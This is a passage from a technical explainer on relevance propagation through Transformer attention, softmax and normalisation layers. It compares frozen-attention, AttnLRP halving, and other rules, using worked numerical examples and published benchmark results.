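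- If the tokens $x_s$ grow by δ, the scores cause the same change again, and the larger values add $\delta \, o_t$.

Multiplying these changes by $\partial f / \partial o_t$ and adding the results gives the proposition. The $\delta \, o_t$ part gives $R(o_t)$, and the two changes in the scores give the two covariances.

Ali and colleagues assume centring to get a simple equation, and they give a more general one in their appendix. The general equation contains the terms $\mathbb{E}_t[(e_t - \mathbb{E}_t[e_t])\,x]$ and $\mathbb{E}_t[e_t\,(x - \mathbb{E}_t[x])]$. Each equals the covariance, because subtracting the mean from one factor is enough, so the result holds without centring. It does need query and key projections without biases, since otherwise the scores would not scale with the tokens.

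In the running example, scores of 1.39 and 0 produce the weights 0.8 and 0.2. The covariance between these scores and the values 5 and 10 is −1.11. It is negative because the head attends most to the token with the smaller value, so larger scores lower the output. If the explained output is the weighted sum itself, gradient × input gives a total of 6 − 2.22 = 3.78 instead of 6. The covariance is zero if all the scores or all the values are equal, and close to zero if nearly all the weight falls on one token. The error therefore varies from head to head, and the explanation gives some heads too much relevance and others too little.

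### Freezing the attention weights

The remedy that Ali and colleagues chose is to treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head becomes a linear layer with coefficients $a_{ts}$, and the usual rule for linear layers applies to each component:

$$R(x_{sp}) = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts} x_{sp}}{\sum_{s'} a_{ts'} x_{s'p}} \, R(o_{tp}).$$

Freezing the attention weights removes both covariance terms, because they came from changes in the weights. The query tokens $x'_t$ get a relevance of zero. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. In Ali et al.'s tests, most of the improvement over gradient × input came from their rule for layer normalisation, and freezing the attention weights alone added less.

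Before Transformers, researchers used this idea for LSTMs, an earlier kind of network for text in which numbers called gates control how much of a signal passes through. Arras and colleagues call it the signal-take-all rule. When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal receives all the relevance and the gate receives none. In attention, the weight is the gate and the value is the signal.

### What freezing leaves out

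With frozen attention weights, an explanation can show which tokens supplied the information that a head moved, but not why the head attended to those tokens. Anthropic's work on attribution graphs provides some of the clearest examples. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs to show how a language model computes its answer to one prompt. The nodes are mainly features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often interpret, and the edges are the linear effects of one node on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues make these effects linear by freezing the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation layers.

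Ameisen and colleagues give the model a prompt that introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", then opens a bracket with the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that the word acts mainly by steering attention, an effect the graph cannot represent.

The omission can be much more serious. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen, et al., 2025) describes the earlier graphs as useless for many prompts. In one prompt, the narrator mentions visiting Aunt Sally, then begins a second sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and the model correctly adds "Sally". The graph contains a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which is accurate but doesn't show how the model found the right name to copy. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice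 question traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified B as correct.

Kamath and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the missing information was in the attention scores. They selected the heads that carried "Sally" to the answer, roughly 3–10% of all heads. At the first "Sally", they suppressed a feature for names of aunts and uncles, but only where it entered those heads' attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of copying "Sally". A frozen-attention account assigns no relevance to this route through the scores, by construction.

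### Halving each term

AttnLRP keeps the queries and keys in the account. Achtibat and colleagues first treat $o_{tp}$ as a plain sum of terms $a_{ts} v_{sp}$, and share its relevance among the terms by the ε-rule. They then split each term's relevance equally between its two factors:

$$R(a_{ts}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ts} v_{sp}}{2 o_{tp} + \varepsilon} R(o_{tp}), \qquad R(v_{sp}) = \sum_t \frac{a_{ts} v_{sp}}{2 o_{tp} + \varepsilon} R(o_{tp}).$$

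The same rule splits the relevance of each score between the query and the key, and the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ cancels out of the fractions.

The equal split follows from a first-order expansion of a single term $u = av$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $v$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $a$. With derivatives at the actual input and contributions measured from zero, each factor's linear term is therefore $av = u$. The linear terms add up to $2u$, so the constant must be $-u$. The result depends on what happens to that constant:

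| Treatment of the constant | Factor $a$ | Factor $v$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs relevance | $u$ | $u$ | $-u$ |
| Spread equally | $u/2$ | $u/2$ | – |
| Dropped, with linear terms sharing in proportion | $u/2$ | $u/2$ | – |

The top row shows the same doubling as before, but now a negative constant offsets the excess. Achtibat and colleagues reject this option because a product is zero when its factors are zero. Spreading and dropping gave very different answers for the function in the previous section, but they agree for a product. For $N$ factors, the linear terms sum to $Nu$, the constant is $(1 - N)u$, and each factor gets $1/N$ of the relevance. Spreading is also safe here because if either factor is zero, the whole term is zero and receives no relevance to spread.

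Voita's expansion formula would give the same split. For a weighted sum with both weights and values as inputs, $f(0) = 0$, and each factor of a term contributes $a_{ts} v_{sp}$. Sharing relevance in proportion to these equal contributions gives each factor half of the term's relevance. The doubling arises only because Voita and colleagues treat the product as linear and use the expansion formula only for the softmax.

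Achtibat and colleagues give a second derivation from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method adds the players one at a time, records how much each changes the payoff, and averages over all possible orders. Here the players are the factors $a$ and $v$, the payoff is their product, and an absent factor is set to zero. Adding the first factor leaves the product at zero, and adding the second changes it to $av$. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets $av/2$.

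In the running example, with an output of 6 and a relevance of 6, the treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.2 | Value 5 | Value 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule for each factor | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Rescale the two sides | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Freeze the weights | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Halve each term | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

### What halving assumes

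An equal split gives both factors the same credit regardless of what they do in the model. This is hard to justify when an attention weight carries no information about the input. At the first position of a model that reads from left to right, the head can attend only to that one token, so the weight is always 1. The equal split still assigns the weight half the relevance. AttnLRP's softmax rule then passes none of that half on to the score, so it never reaches a token. In the Aunt Sally prompt, half may be too little for the weight, because choosing the right token mattered most.

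The Shapley derivation depends on the choice of baseline, so it does not settle how to divide relevance between weights and values. Zero is a natural baseline for a value, but attention weights must sum to 1 and so cannot all be zero. Uniform attention is a reasonable alternative for them. With two tokens, the baseline weight is then 0.5, and the same averaging gives the weight $a$ a credit of $(a - 0.5)v/2$ and the value $v$ a credit of $(a + 0.5)v/2$. In the running example, the weights get 0.75 and −1.5, and the values get 3.25 and 3.5. The total is still 6, but the values now receive 6.75, more than the whole output, and the weights receive −0.75. The weights' total is negative because they lowered the output from the 7.5 that uniform attention would have produced. A weight equal to the uniform baseline gets no credit, which also resolves the case of the first position.

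The choice of rule also affects which tokens receive relevance. Freezing sends all the relevance of a term $a_{ts} v_{sp}$ to the token at position $s$. Halving sends half of it there through the value. If the softmax passed the other half unchanged to the matching score, a quarter of the term's relevance would go to position $s$ through the key and a quarter to position $t$ through the query. But the softmax rule mixes the scores and absorbs some relevance, so the final shares differ.

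No single rule performs best on every model in benchmarks. For standard vision Transformers, Achtibat and colleagues found so little difference between the rules that they recommend freezing attention when efficiency matters.

### The same product in other layers

Many recent language models use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two computed vectors entry by entry:

$$h = g(W_1 x) \odot (W_2 x).$$

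The halving rule applies unchanged, and the alternative is again the signal-take-all rule, with $g(W_1 x)$ as the gate. The choice has a smaller immediate effect than in attention because both factors come from the same token. Relevance stays at that token's position under either rule, and the choice affects only which neurons receive it.

Mixture-of-experts models add another product. A small router network uses a softmax to compute weights for several feed-forward networks, called experts, and the layer sums the experts' weighted outputs, much as an attention head sums weighted values. Freezing the router's weights leaves out why those experts were selected, just as freezing attention leaves out why a head attended to particular tokens. Achtibat and colleagues link AttnLRP's especially large advantage on Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model, to its expert layers and gated feed-forward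 layers.

### Methods that still freeze attention

Freezing the attention weights remained common in 2025 and 2026, even after AttnLRP offered an alternative. ALTI-Logit, which splits a logit into contributions from each layer and token, treats the attention weights as constants, and Arras and colleagues did the same when they extended it to Llama models in 2025. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision Transformers, computes terms such as the attention weights from a second copy of each layer's input and takes no gradient through that copy.

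*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reinterprets relevance propagation as a game between two players who route relevance down through the network. It also fixes the attention weights and routes relevance only through the values. On a vision Transformer, letting the full gradient through the attention block lowered the method's score for locating objects from 0.711 to 0.624. This supports freezing the attention weights over using the plain gradient, which has the covariance problem, but it doesn't compare freezing with halving.

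Research on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, has also moved towards explaining attention. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) treat the reason each head attends where it does as a crucial part of any circuit, and they designed their tracing method, ACC++, around it.

Kamath and colleagues keep the attention weights frozen when tracing information between tokens, and explain the attention scores separately. They write the query and the key each as a sum of features, a bias and an error term, then multiply out the dot product. The score becomes a sum of terms, each from one query-side component and one key-side component. They assign each term to the pair, so they don't have to divide credit between its two factors. The result is a list of pairs rather than a relevance score for each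 token. It also explains only the scores, while the attention weight at one position also depends on the scores at all the others.

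## The softmax that turns scores into attention weights

Unless a method freezes attention, it must next propagate the relevance on the attention weights back through the softmax to the scores. The softmax acts on each query position separately. For a given query position, let $e_s$ and $a_s$ be the score and weight for position $s$, and let $N$ be the number of positions the query can attend to.

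### The derivative of the softmax

The logarithm of a weight is

$$\log a_j = e_j - \log \sum_k \exp(e_k).$$

Its derivative with respect to $e_i$ is $1 - a_i$ when $i = j$ and $-a_i$ otherwise. Multiplying by $a_j$ gives the derivative of the weight itself:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial e_i} = \begin{cases} a_j(1 - a_j) & \text{if } i = j, \\ -a_j a_i & \text{if } i \neq j. \end{cases}$$

Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others. The changes cancel, because the weights always sum to 1.

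### Three rules

The identity rule gives each score the relevance of its own weight, so $R(e_i) = R(a_i)$. It conserves relevance and needs no computation. Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to Ding and colleagues, who applied LRP to translation models in 2017. The attribution is partly an assumption, because Ding and colleagues skipped non-linear activation functions without discussing the softmax explicitly. Achtibat and colleagues say that Chefer and colleagues also use the identity rule, but the general formula of Chefer and colleagues multiplies each input by its derivative, which would give AttnLRP's rule if applied literally to the softmax.

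LRP normally applies the identity rule only to functions with one input and one output. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) rejects the rule for the softmax because each output depends on every input.

Voita and colleagues apply their expansion formula to each weight. When all scores are zero, every weight equals $1/N$. Spreading this constant over the $N$ scores gives each of them $1/N^2$:

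$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{N^2} + e_i \, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial e_i}.$$

The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 then divides all of $R(a_j)$ among the scores in proportion to their positive terms.

AttnLRP uses the same derivative and also measures contributions from zero, but it divides each linear term by the actual weight:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = e_i \, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial e_i} \, \frac{R(a_j)}{a_j}.$$

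The derivative contains a factor $a_j$, which cancels the denominator. Score $i$ therefore receives $e_i (1 - a_i) R(a_i)$ from its own weight and $-e_i a_i R(a_j)$ from every other weight. These messages add up to

$$R(e_i) = e_i \Big( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j) \Big).$$

The constant absorbs whatever the scores do not receive.

With the halving rule and a single value component, the expression in brackets equals $\tfrac{1}{2} a_i (v_i - o) R(o)/o$, where $o$ is the head's output. A score therefore gets relevance only if the value at its position differs from the weighted average $o$. In the earlier example, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 had relevance 2 and 1, and the scores were 1.39 and 0. The score of 1.39 gets 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3), or about −0.55, and the score of 0 gets nothing. The −0.55 is half the covariance of −1.11 that broke conservation under gradient × input, and it is negative for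 the same reason.

### Scores of 2 and 0

Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 have weights of 0.881 and 0.119. All four derivatives have the same size, 0.105.

For the weight of 0.881, the score of 2 has a linear term of 2 × 0.105 = 0.210, and the score of 0 has a linear term of zero. Voita and colleagues add 0.25 to each, which gives 0.460 and 0.250. These terms sum to 0.710 rather than 0.881, but the αβ-rule uses only their proportions, so the score of 0 gets 35% of the weight's relevance. AttnLRP divides 0.210 by 0.881, so the score of 2 gets 24%, the score of 0 gets nothing and the constant gets 76%.

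| Relevance comes from | Rule | Score of 2 | Score of 0 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.881 | Identity | 100% | 0% | – |
| Weight 0.881 | Voita and colleagues | 65% | 35% | – |
| Weight 0.881 | AttnLRP | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Weight 0.119 | Identity | 0% | 100% | – |
| Weight 0.119 | Voita and colleagues | 14% | 86% | – |
| Weight 0.119 | AttnLRP | −176% | 0% | 276% |

The negative entry makes sense because the score of 2 lowers the other token's weight, which works against the output if that weight supports it. The entry's size is less intuitive, because the constant has to absorb almost three times the incoming relevance.

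Achtibat and colleagues also give a version for vision Transformers that keeps only positive terms, including a positive constant. In this example, it again passes 24% of the larger weight's relevance to the score of 2 but leaves all of the smaller weight's relevance with the constant. This version takes more computation because clipping the negative terms requires handling each pair of score and weight separately.

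### What the constant stands for

Ali and colleagues argued that the linear version of a non-linear function should not include a constant. Achtibat and colleagues make an exception for the softmax because its outputs are nonzero when all its inputs are zero. In that case it returns $1/N$ for every position, which they treat as a virtual bias. Arras and colleagues accept this comparison to a bias.

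The argument explains only part of the constant's share. In the example, the softmax returns 0.5 at zero, which is 57% of the 0.881 weight. The constant's share is 76%, and the remaining 19 percentage points are the error of the linear approximation.

In a long text the virtual bias nearly disappears. If 999 other tokens have a score of 0, one token needs a score of 8.9 to reach the same weight of 0.881, while the softmax at zero returns only 0.001. AttnLRP then assigns 106% of the relevance to the score and −6% to the constant, and nearly all of that −6% is approximation error. The 76% in the two-token example therefore doesn't indicate how much relevance a real attention head loses.

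### Why relevance on a near-zero score explodes

After the softmax, relevance propagates through the query-key product. Each score is a sum of many terms $q_r k_r / \sqrt{d_k}$, so a score near zero often results from large positive and negative terms that cancel. If such a score has relevance, the ε-rule splits that relevance into very large messages of opposite sign, as in the earlier example with contributions of 3 and −3.

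Both the identity rule and equal spreading can put relevance on such a score. AttnLRP avoids the problem because its softmax rule multiplies by $e_i$, and the ε-rule then divides by $e_i$. Before the split between query and key, each term of the dot product receives

$$\frac{q_r k_r}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Big( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j) \Big),$$

which contains no small denominator. Arras and colleagues use this in their implementation. They compute AttnLRP as a modified gradient × input, so no fraction appears and the calculation needs no stabiliser.

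The growth can compound, because the large messages pass down to the next attention layer, where they may meet more near-zero scores.

### The comparison on LLaMA 2

Achtibat and colleagues compared four treatments of the softmax on the language model LLaMA 2-7b. The prompt contained part of the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and a question about how high climbers got in 1922. The model had generated its answer up to "8,", and the researchers explained the logit of the next token, which was correctly "3".

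| Treatment of the softmax | Range of relevance | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | −4 to 4 | Correct token strongest |
| Frozen attention | −4 to 4 | Strong focus on the start-of-text marker, more background noise |
| Identity rule | About ±10¹⁵ | Like random noise |
| Constant spread equally | About ±10¹⁵ | Like random noise |

LLaMA 2-7b has 32 layers, so average growth of just under threefold per layer is enough to take relevance from 4 to 10¹⁵. Conservation is also useless in practice at that size, because the experiments used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Even if the huge scores cancelled exactly in theory, rounding errors would be far larger than an ordinary logit.

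The comparison changed only the softmax rule and kept AttnLRP's rules for every other operation, so it does not test the complete method of Voita and colleagues. It applied the ε-rule after spreading relevance equally, whereas Voita and colleagues use the αβ-rule at that step. The αβ-rule has only positive terms in its denominator, which prevents this kind of explosion.

The spreading also differs slightly because Achtibat and colleagues count the approximation error as part of the constant. For the weight of 0.881, the score of 0 would get 38% instead of 35%.

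The experiment is good evidence against combining either unstable softmax rule with the ε-rule. Because it used only one prompt, it is much weaker evidence on whether AttnLRP is better than frozen attention.

### Saturated heads

An attention weight $a$ close to 1 barely responds to a small change in its score, because the derivative $a(1 - a)$ is close to zero. This is called saturation. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) notes that large query-key products cause saturation, and that attention divides the scores by a constant because the tiny gradients can harm training. Scaling makes saturation less common but does not rule it out.

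With two tokens, one of them at a score of 0, the larger weight's relevance divides as follows:

| Scores | Larger weight | AttnLRP: larger score | AttnLRP: constant | Voita: larger score | Voita: score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 27% | 73% | 64% | 36% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.881 | 24% | 76% | 65% | 35% |
| 5 and 0 | 0.993 | 3% | 97% | 53% | 47% |
| 10 and 0 | 0.99995 | 0.05% | 99.95% | 50% | 50% |

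As a head concentrates its weight on one token, AttnLRP eventually passes less relevance to that token's score. Under Voita's rule, the linear term vanishes and leaves only the constants, which are equal for every score. For example, if one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 20 and the rest have 0, the head puts practically all its weight on that token, yet the other 999 scores receive 96% of the weight's relevance.

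Both rules fail here because a derivative describes only small changes. If the score of 10 fell to 0, its weight would fall from 0.99995 to 0.5, but the derivative predicts a fall of 0.0005, about a thousand times too small. The derivative also underestimates the effect of a large rise in the score of a token that a head almost ignores. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 10 for the smaller weight in the last row.

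Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can stop all relevance at the softmax. They consider this less serious inside attention, because half of the relevance still passes through the values. The explanation is therefore not empty, but the queries and keys of a saturated head receive almost no relevance. A softmax at the model's output has no such value path, so they suggest raising its temperature, which means dividing the scores by a number greater than 1 to flatten the resulting probabilities. They did not test this, since they always explained logits.

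Attribution patching has the same problem. It uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one activation took its value from a different prompt. *AtP* (2024) found that this estimate ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. The paper instead recomputes the softmax with the changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. This greatly reduced the number of missed components and took less compute than two forward passes. However, the method needs a second prompt for comparison, and it estimates the effect of a change rather than dividing the output into shares.

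### Tokens that can replace each other

A score can also lose its relevance in a head that spreads its attention. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, rewrite the gradient of the output with respect to a score as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = a_i \sum_k a_k (g_i - g_k), \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

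If all the tokens that receive much attention have similar values, the differences $g_i - g_k$ and the gradient are close to zero. Lowering one token's score moves weight to another token that supplies the same information. The researchers call this attention self-repair.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.997. Setting either score of 5 to zero lowers the output by only 0.003, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.33. AttnLRP uses the gradient at the original scores, so the constant term of its Taylor expansion absorbs 98% of the relevance on the attention weights.

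Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on thresholds they chose to get a countable set of cases. Their remedy leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at temperature 2 before taking its derivative. In the three-token example, this raises the third token's weight from 0.003 to 0.039, which makes the expression above about 11 times larger for each token with a score of 5.

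The temperature change brought only a small practical gain. In an ablation with 30 combinations of model and dataset, Edin and colleagues measured how far the prediction fell when they removed the tokens with the highest scores. Restoring the ordinary softmax derivative made the result worse in 17 cases, better in nine and no different in four. Removing the halving rule for products made it worse in all 30, by between 0.09 and 0.63 points. They call the temperature change a naive solution because it assumes that any change to the input affects all the interchangeable scores together.

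In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead locate important components by training a ranking of them, repeatedly replacing the activations of those ranked lower. Their method outperformed both AttnLRP and the temperature method on a benchmark for this task, but it requires training on many examples, whereas relevance propagation explains a single output in one backward pass.

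### Adding a constant to every score

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number $c$ to all of them multiplies every exponential by $\exp(c)$, which cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(e_i + c)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k + c)} = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}.$$

AttnLRP multiplies by the score itself, so its result does change. Each score gains $c \, (R(a_i) - a_i \sum_j R(a_j))$. These gains sum to zero, so the total for the scores stays the same while its division between them shifts. For the weight of 0.881:

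| Scores | Higher score | Lower score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| 1 and −1 | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| 0 and −2 | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| 102 and 100 | 1,216% | −1,192% | 76% |

The attention weights are identical in all four rows. The softmax returns $1/N$ whenever all the scores are equal, whether or not they are zero, so the argument for a virtual bias does not justify measuring from zero in particular.

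Some shifts in the scores don't change the tokens' relevance. A bias in the key projection adds the same amount to every score at a query position, but when the ε-rule passes relevance back through that projection, the bias absorbs exactly the extra relevance. The query's relevance doesn't change either, because the changes in the scores' relevance sum to zero. But a component that all the keys share and that the model computes from the tokens themselves moves relevance from one token to another, even though it has no effect on the attention weights.

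Measuring each score from the average score instead of from zero would remove AttnLRP's sensitivity to shifts. Scores of 2 and 0 would then get 12% each. But the score of 0 would have relevance again, and the ε-rule below could make that relevance explode. AttnLRP avoids this instability by measuring from zero.

Image classifiers have the same weakness at their output. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it by altering a network to add the same amount to every class score. The probabilities stayed the same, but a heatmap computed from the pre-softmax scores changed radically.

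AttnLRP's rule for products also depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three factors get relevance of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The paper also compared two small attention networks without a softmax that had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1.

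### With and without the softmax step

You et al. also tested whether passing relevance through the softmax improves an explanation. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the logit, and compared these changes with the relevance scores.

| Dataset | AttnLRP | Frozen attention |
|---|---|---|
| SST (short texts) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
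| IMDB (longer reviews) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The numbers are average correlations with the effect of masking. Frozen attention did much better on the short texts and about equally well on the long ones. Freezing individual layers helped most in the middle and later parts of the network.

You et al. attribute much of the gap to the softmax rule and propose two reasons. The first is that LRP spreads relevance evenly when all scores are equal, even if no token matters. This describes a rule that spreads relevance equally better than it describes AttnLRP, which gives the scores no relevance when they are all zero. The second reason, the error of the linear approximation, does apply to AttnLRP. With two scores of 10, AttnLRP passes 5 times a weight's relevance to its own score and −5 times that relevance to the other.

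The experiment can't isolate the effect of the softmax, because freezing attention also changes how relevance divides between weights and values. Masking one token at a time is also an imperfect standard. Like the gradient, it can miss the importance of interchangeable tokens, because the head can shift its attention to another token that supplies the same information. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75).

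How much the softmax rule matters also depends on the role of the attention scores in each case. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that replacing a model's whole internal state at a position still had 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so any softmax rule could account for little of that effect. In the Aunt Sally prompt, however, the attention scores were decisive.

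## Normalisation layers, residual connections and position encodings

Besides attention, a Transformer uses normalisation layers to rescale each token's vector, residual connections to add each attention layer's input to its output, and position encodings to represent where each token is in the sequence. Relevance has to pass through these operations too, and a poor propagation rule for any of them can cancel the benefit of a good rule inside the attention head.

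Transformers arrange normalisation layers and residual connections in one of two ways. A Pre-LayerNorm model such as GPT-2 computes $x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$, so the residual connection bypasses the normalisation. A Post-LayerNorm model such as BERT computes $\text{Norm}(x + \text{Attention}(x))$, which normalises the sum of the residual connection and the attention output.

### The collapse at LayerNorm

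LayerNorm works on one token's vector at a time. For a vector of $N$ neurons with mean $m$, it computes

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - m}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}},$$

usually followed by a learned scale and a learned shift for each neuron. The ε here is a constant that prevents division by zero, and it has nothing to do with the stabiliser in the ε-rule. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by $\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k^2}$.

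Ali and colleagues calculated what gradient × input does here. Their result follows from the same test that produced the covariance terms in attention. Let every neuron in the vector grow by a small fraction δ. The numerator grows by δ, the variance by 2δ, and the square root by $\delta \, \mathrm{Var}[x] / (\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$. Each output grows only by the difference between numerator and denominator, so

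$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bracket is 10⁻⁶/1.000001, or about one millionth, so the loss is 99.9999%. Achtibat and colleagues put it at 99% for the same values. Relevance is lost because doubling a vector barely changes its normalised version, so a method that measures the effect of scaling finds almost no effect. RMSNorm loses relevance in the same way, with the mean square in place of the variance.

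Individual neurons can keep sizeable relevance scores even when those scores cancel in the sum. For example, the vector (2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0) has mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves it practically unchanged. Suppose the explained output is the first normalised neuron, with value 2, and the learned shift is zero.

| Rule | Neuron 1 (value 2) | Neurons 2 and 3 (value −1) | Neurons 4 to 6 (value 0) | Sum |
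|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | −0.17 each | 0 | 0 |
| Same terms, with everything left over spread equally | 0.67 | 0.17 each | 0.33 each | 2 |
| Voita and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Frozen denominator, LayerNorm | 1.67 | 0.17 each | 0 | 2 |
| Identity rule, RMSNorm | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Gradient × input scores can also fail to add up to the output in whole models. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of these scores with the output of two trained Transformers. For the one that classified handwritten digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have equalled.

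### Spreading the constant

Voita and colleagues use their expansion formula here, again measured from zero. LayerNorm turns a zero vector into its learned shift $b_j$, so the constant they spread is the shift and nothing else:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{b_j}{N} + x_i \, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The linear terms sum to about a millionth of the normalised value, by the result above, so the expansion approximates every output by its shift, whatever the input. In the example, it gives an output of 0 instead of 2.

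The αβ-rule masks this failure because it rescales the positive terms until they carry all the relevance. The result is reasonable for the first neuron, but not for the second, whose output is −1. Its linear terms from neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33. Keeping only the positive terms sends half of its relevance to neuron 1, half to neuron 3 and none to neuron 2, although the output is just neuron 2's value after rescaling.

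Achtibat and colleagues call this method unstable at normalisation layers because they define the constant more broadly, as in the second row of the table. Under that definition, half of the relevance goes to neurons whose value is zero, where it can explode as it did after the softmax.

### Freezing the denominator

Ali and colleagues treat $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$ as a fixed number during the backward pass. What remains is the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. In matrix form it multiplies the vector by the centring matrix

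$$C = I - \tfrac{1}{N} \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

which has $1 - 1/N$ on the diagonal and $-1/N$ everywhere else. The usual rule for linear layers then gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i C_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k C_{kj}} \, R(y_j).$$

The frozen factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Ali and colleagues define $N$ as the number of tokens, but standard LayerNorm averages over the neurons of a single token, so $N$ should be the number of entries in that token's vector.

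In one of their tests, freezing the denominator helped more than freezing the attention weights. The test started from a blank text, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the correct class. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised that to 0.855, freezing only the denominator to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. Freezing only the denominator beat gradient × input on all nine datasets, while freezing only the attention weights did slightly worse on two.

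The rule ignores the fact that a large neuron increases the variance and so shrinks every output, including its own. If neuron 1 in the example doubled from 2 to 4, the frozen formula would predict a rise of 1.67 in its output, but the true rise is 0.16. The frozen share describes removal better. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the output by 1.29, compared with a frozen share of 1.67 and a gradient × input score of 0.33. Removal is the more relevant comparison for a method meant to divide up a value rather than predict the effect of a small change.

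Other methods make the same simplification. Arras and colleagues point out that ALTI-Logit holds the standard deviation constant, and the attribution graphs described earlier freeze the denominators.

### The identity rule and its derivation

AttnLRP arrives at the same place by a different argument. Achtibat and colleagues separate the division from the linear steps and write it as $f_j(x) = x_j / g(x)$, where $g$ is the square root. They then take the derivative at zero instead of at the actual input. At zero, $f_j$ has no slope with respect to any neuron except $x_j$, so all the relevance goes straight down:

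$$R(x_j) = R(f_j).$$

The appendix gives the linear term as $x_j/\varepsilon$, but it should be $x_j/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, since $g(0) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the slope is therefore $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The error is harmless because the factor cancels when the rule divides the term by itself.

That cancellation also means that the rule depends little on how accurate the approximation is. With ε = 10⁻⁶ the slope at zero is 1,000, so the linear term for the first neuron is 2,000, for an output of 2. The constant is therefore −1,998, and the rule assigns it to the same neuron. The resulting explanation is sensible even though the slope is far too steep, whereas using the accurate local slope at the actual input gives a useless explanation. The Taylor framework seems to permit both results, and the case for this one seems to rest on conservation and the tests rather than on the derivation,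 which Achtibat and colleagues present as a proof that Ali's heuristic belongs to the framework.

For RMSNorm, the identity rule applies to the whole division. For LayerNorm, AttnLRP still applies the ε-rule to the subtraction of the mean, which makes its treatment of LayerNorm equivalent to Ali's rule. The learned scale passes relevance through unchanged, but the learned shift absorbs some of it, as any bias does. For example, if an output of 2 includes a shift of 0.5, the shift absorbs a quarter of the output's relevance.

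Normalisation handles each token separately, so any rule that conserves relevance leaves every token's total unchanged at this step. The rules differ only in how they distribute that total across the token's neurons, which affects how the layers below propagate it. Residual connections affect the totals more directly.

### How a residual connection divides relevance

At a residual connection, each neuron is the sum of a value $x_j$ from the skipped path and a value $y_j$ from the attention layer. The ε-rule, without its stabiliser, shares relevance in proportion to the two values:

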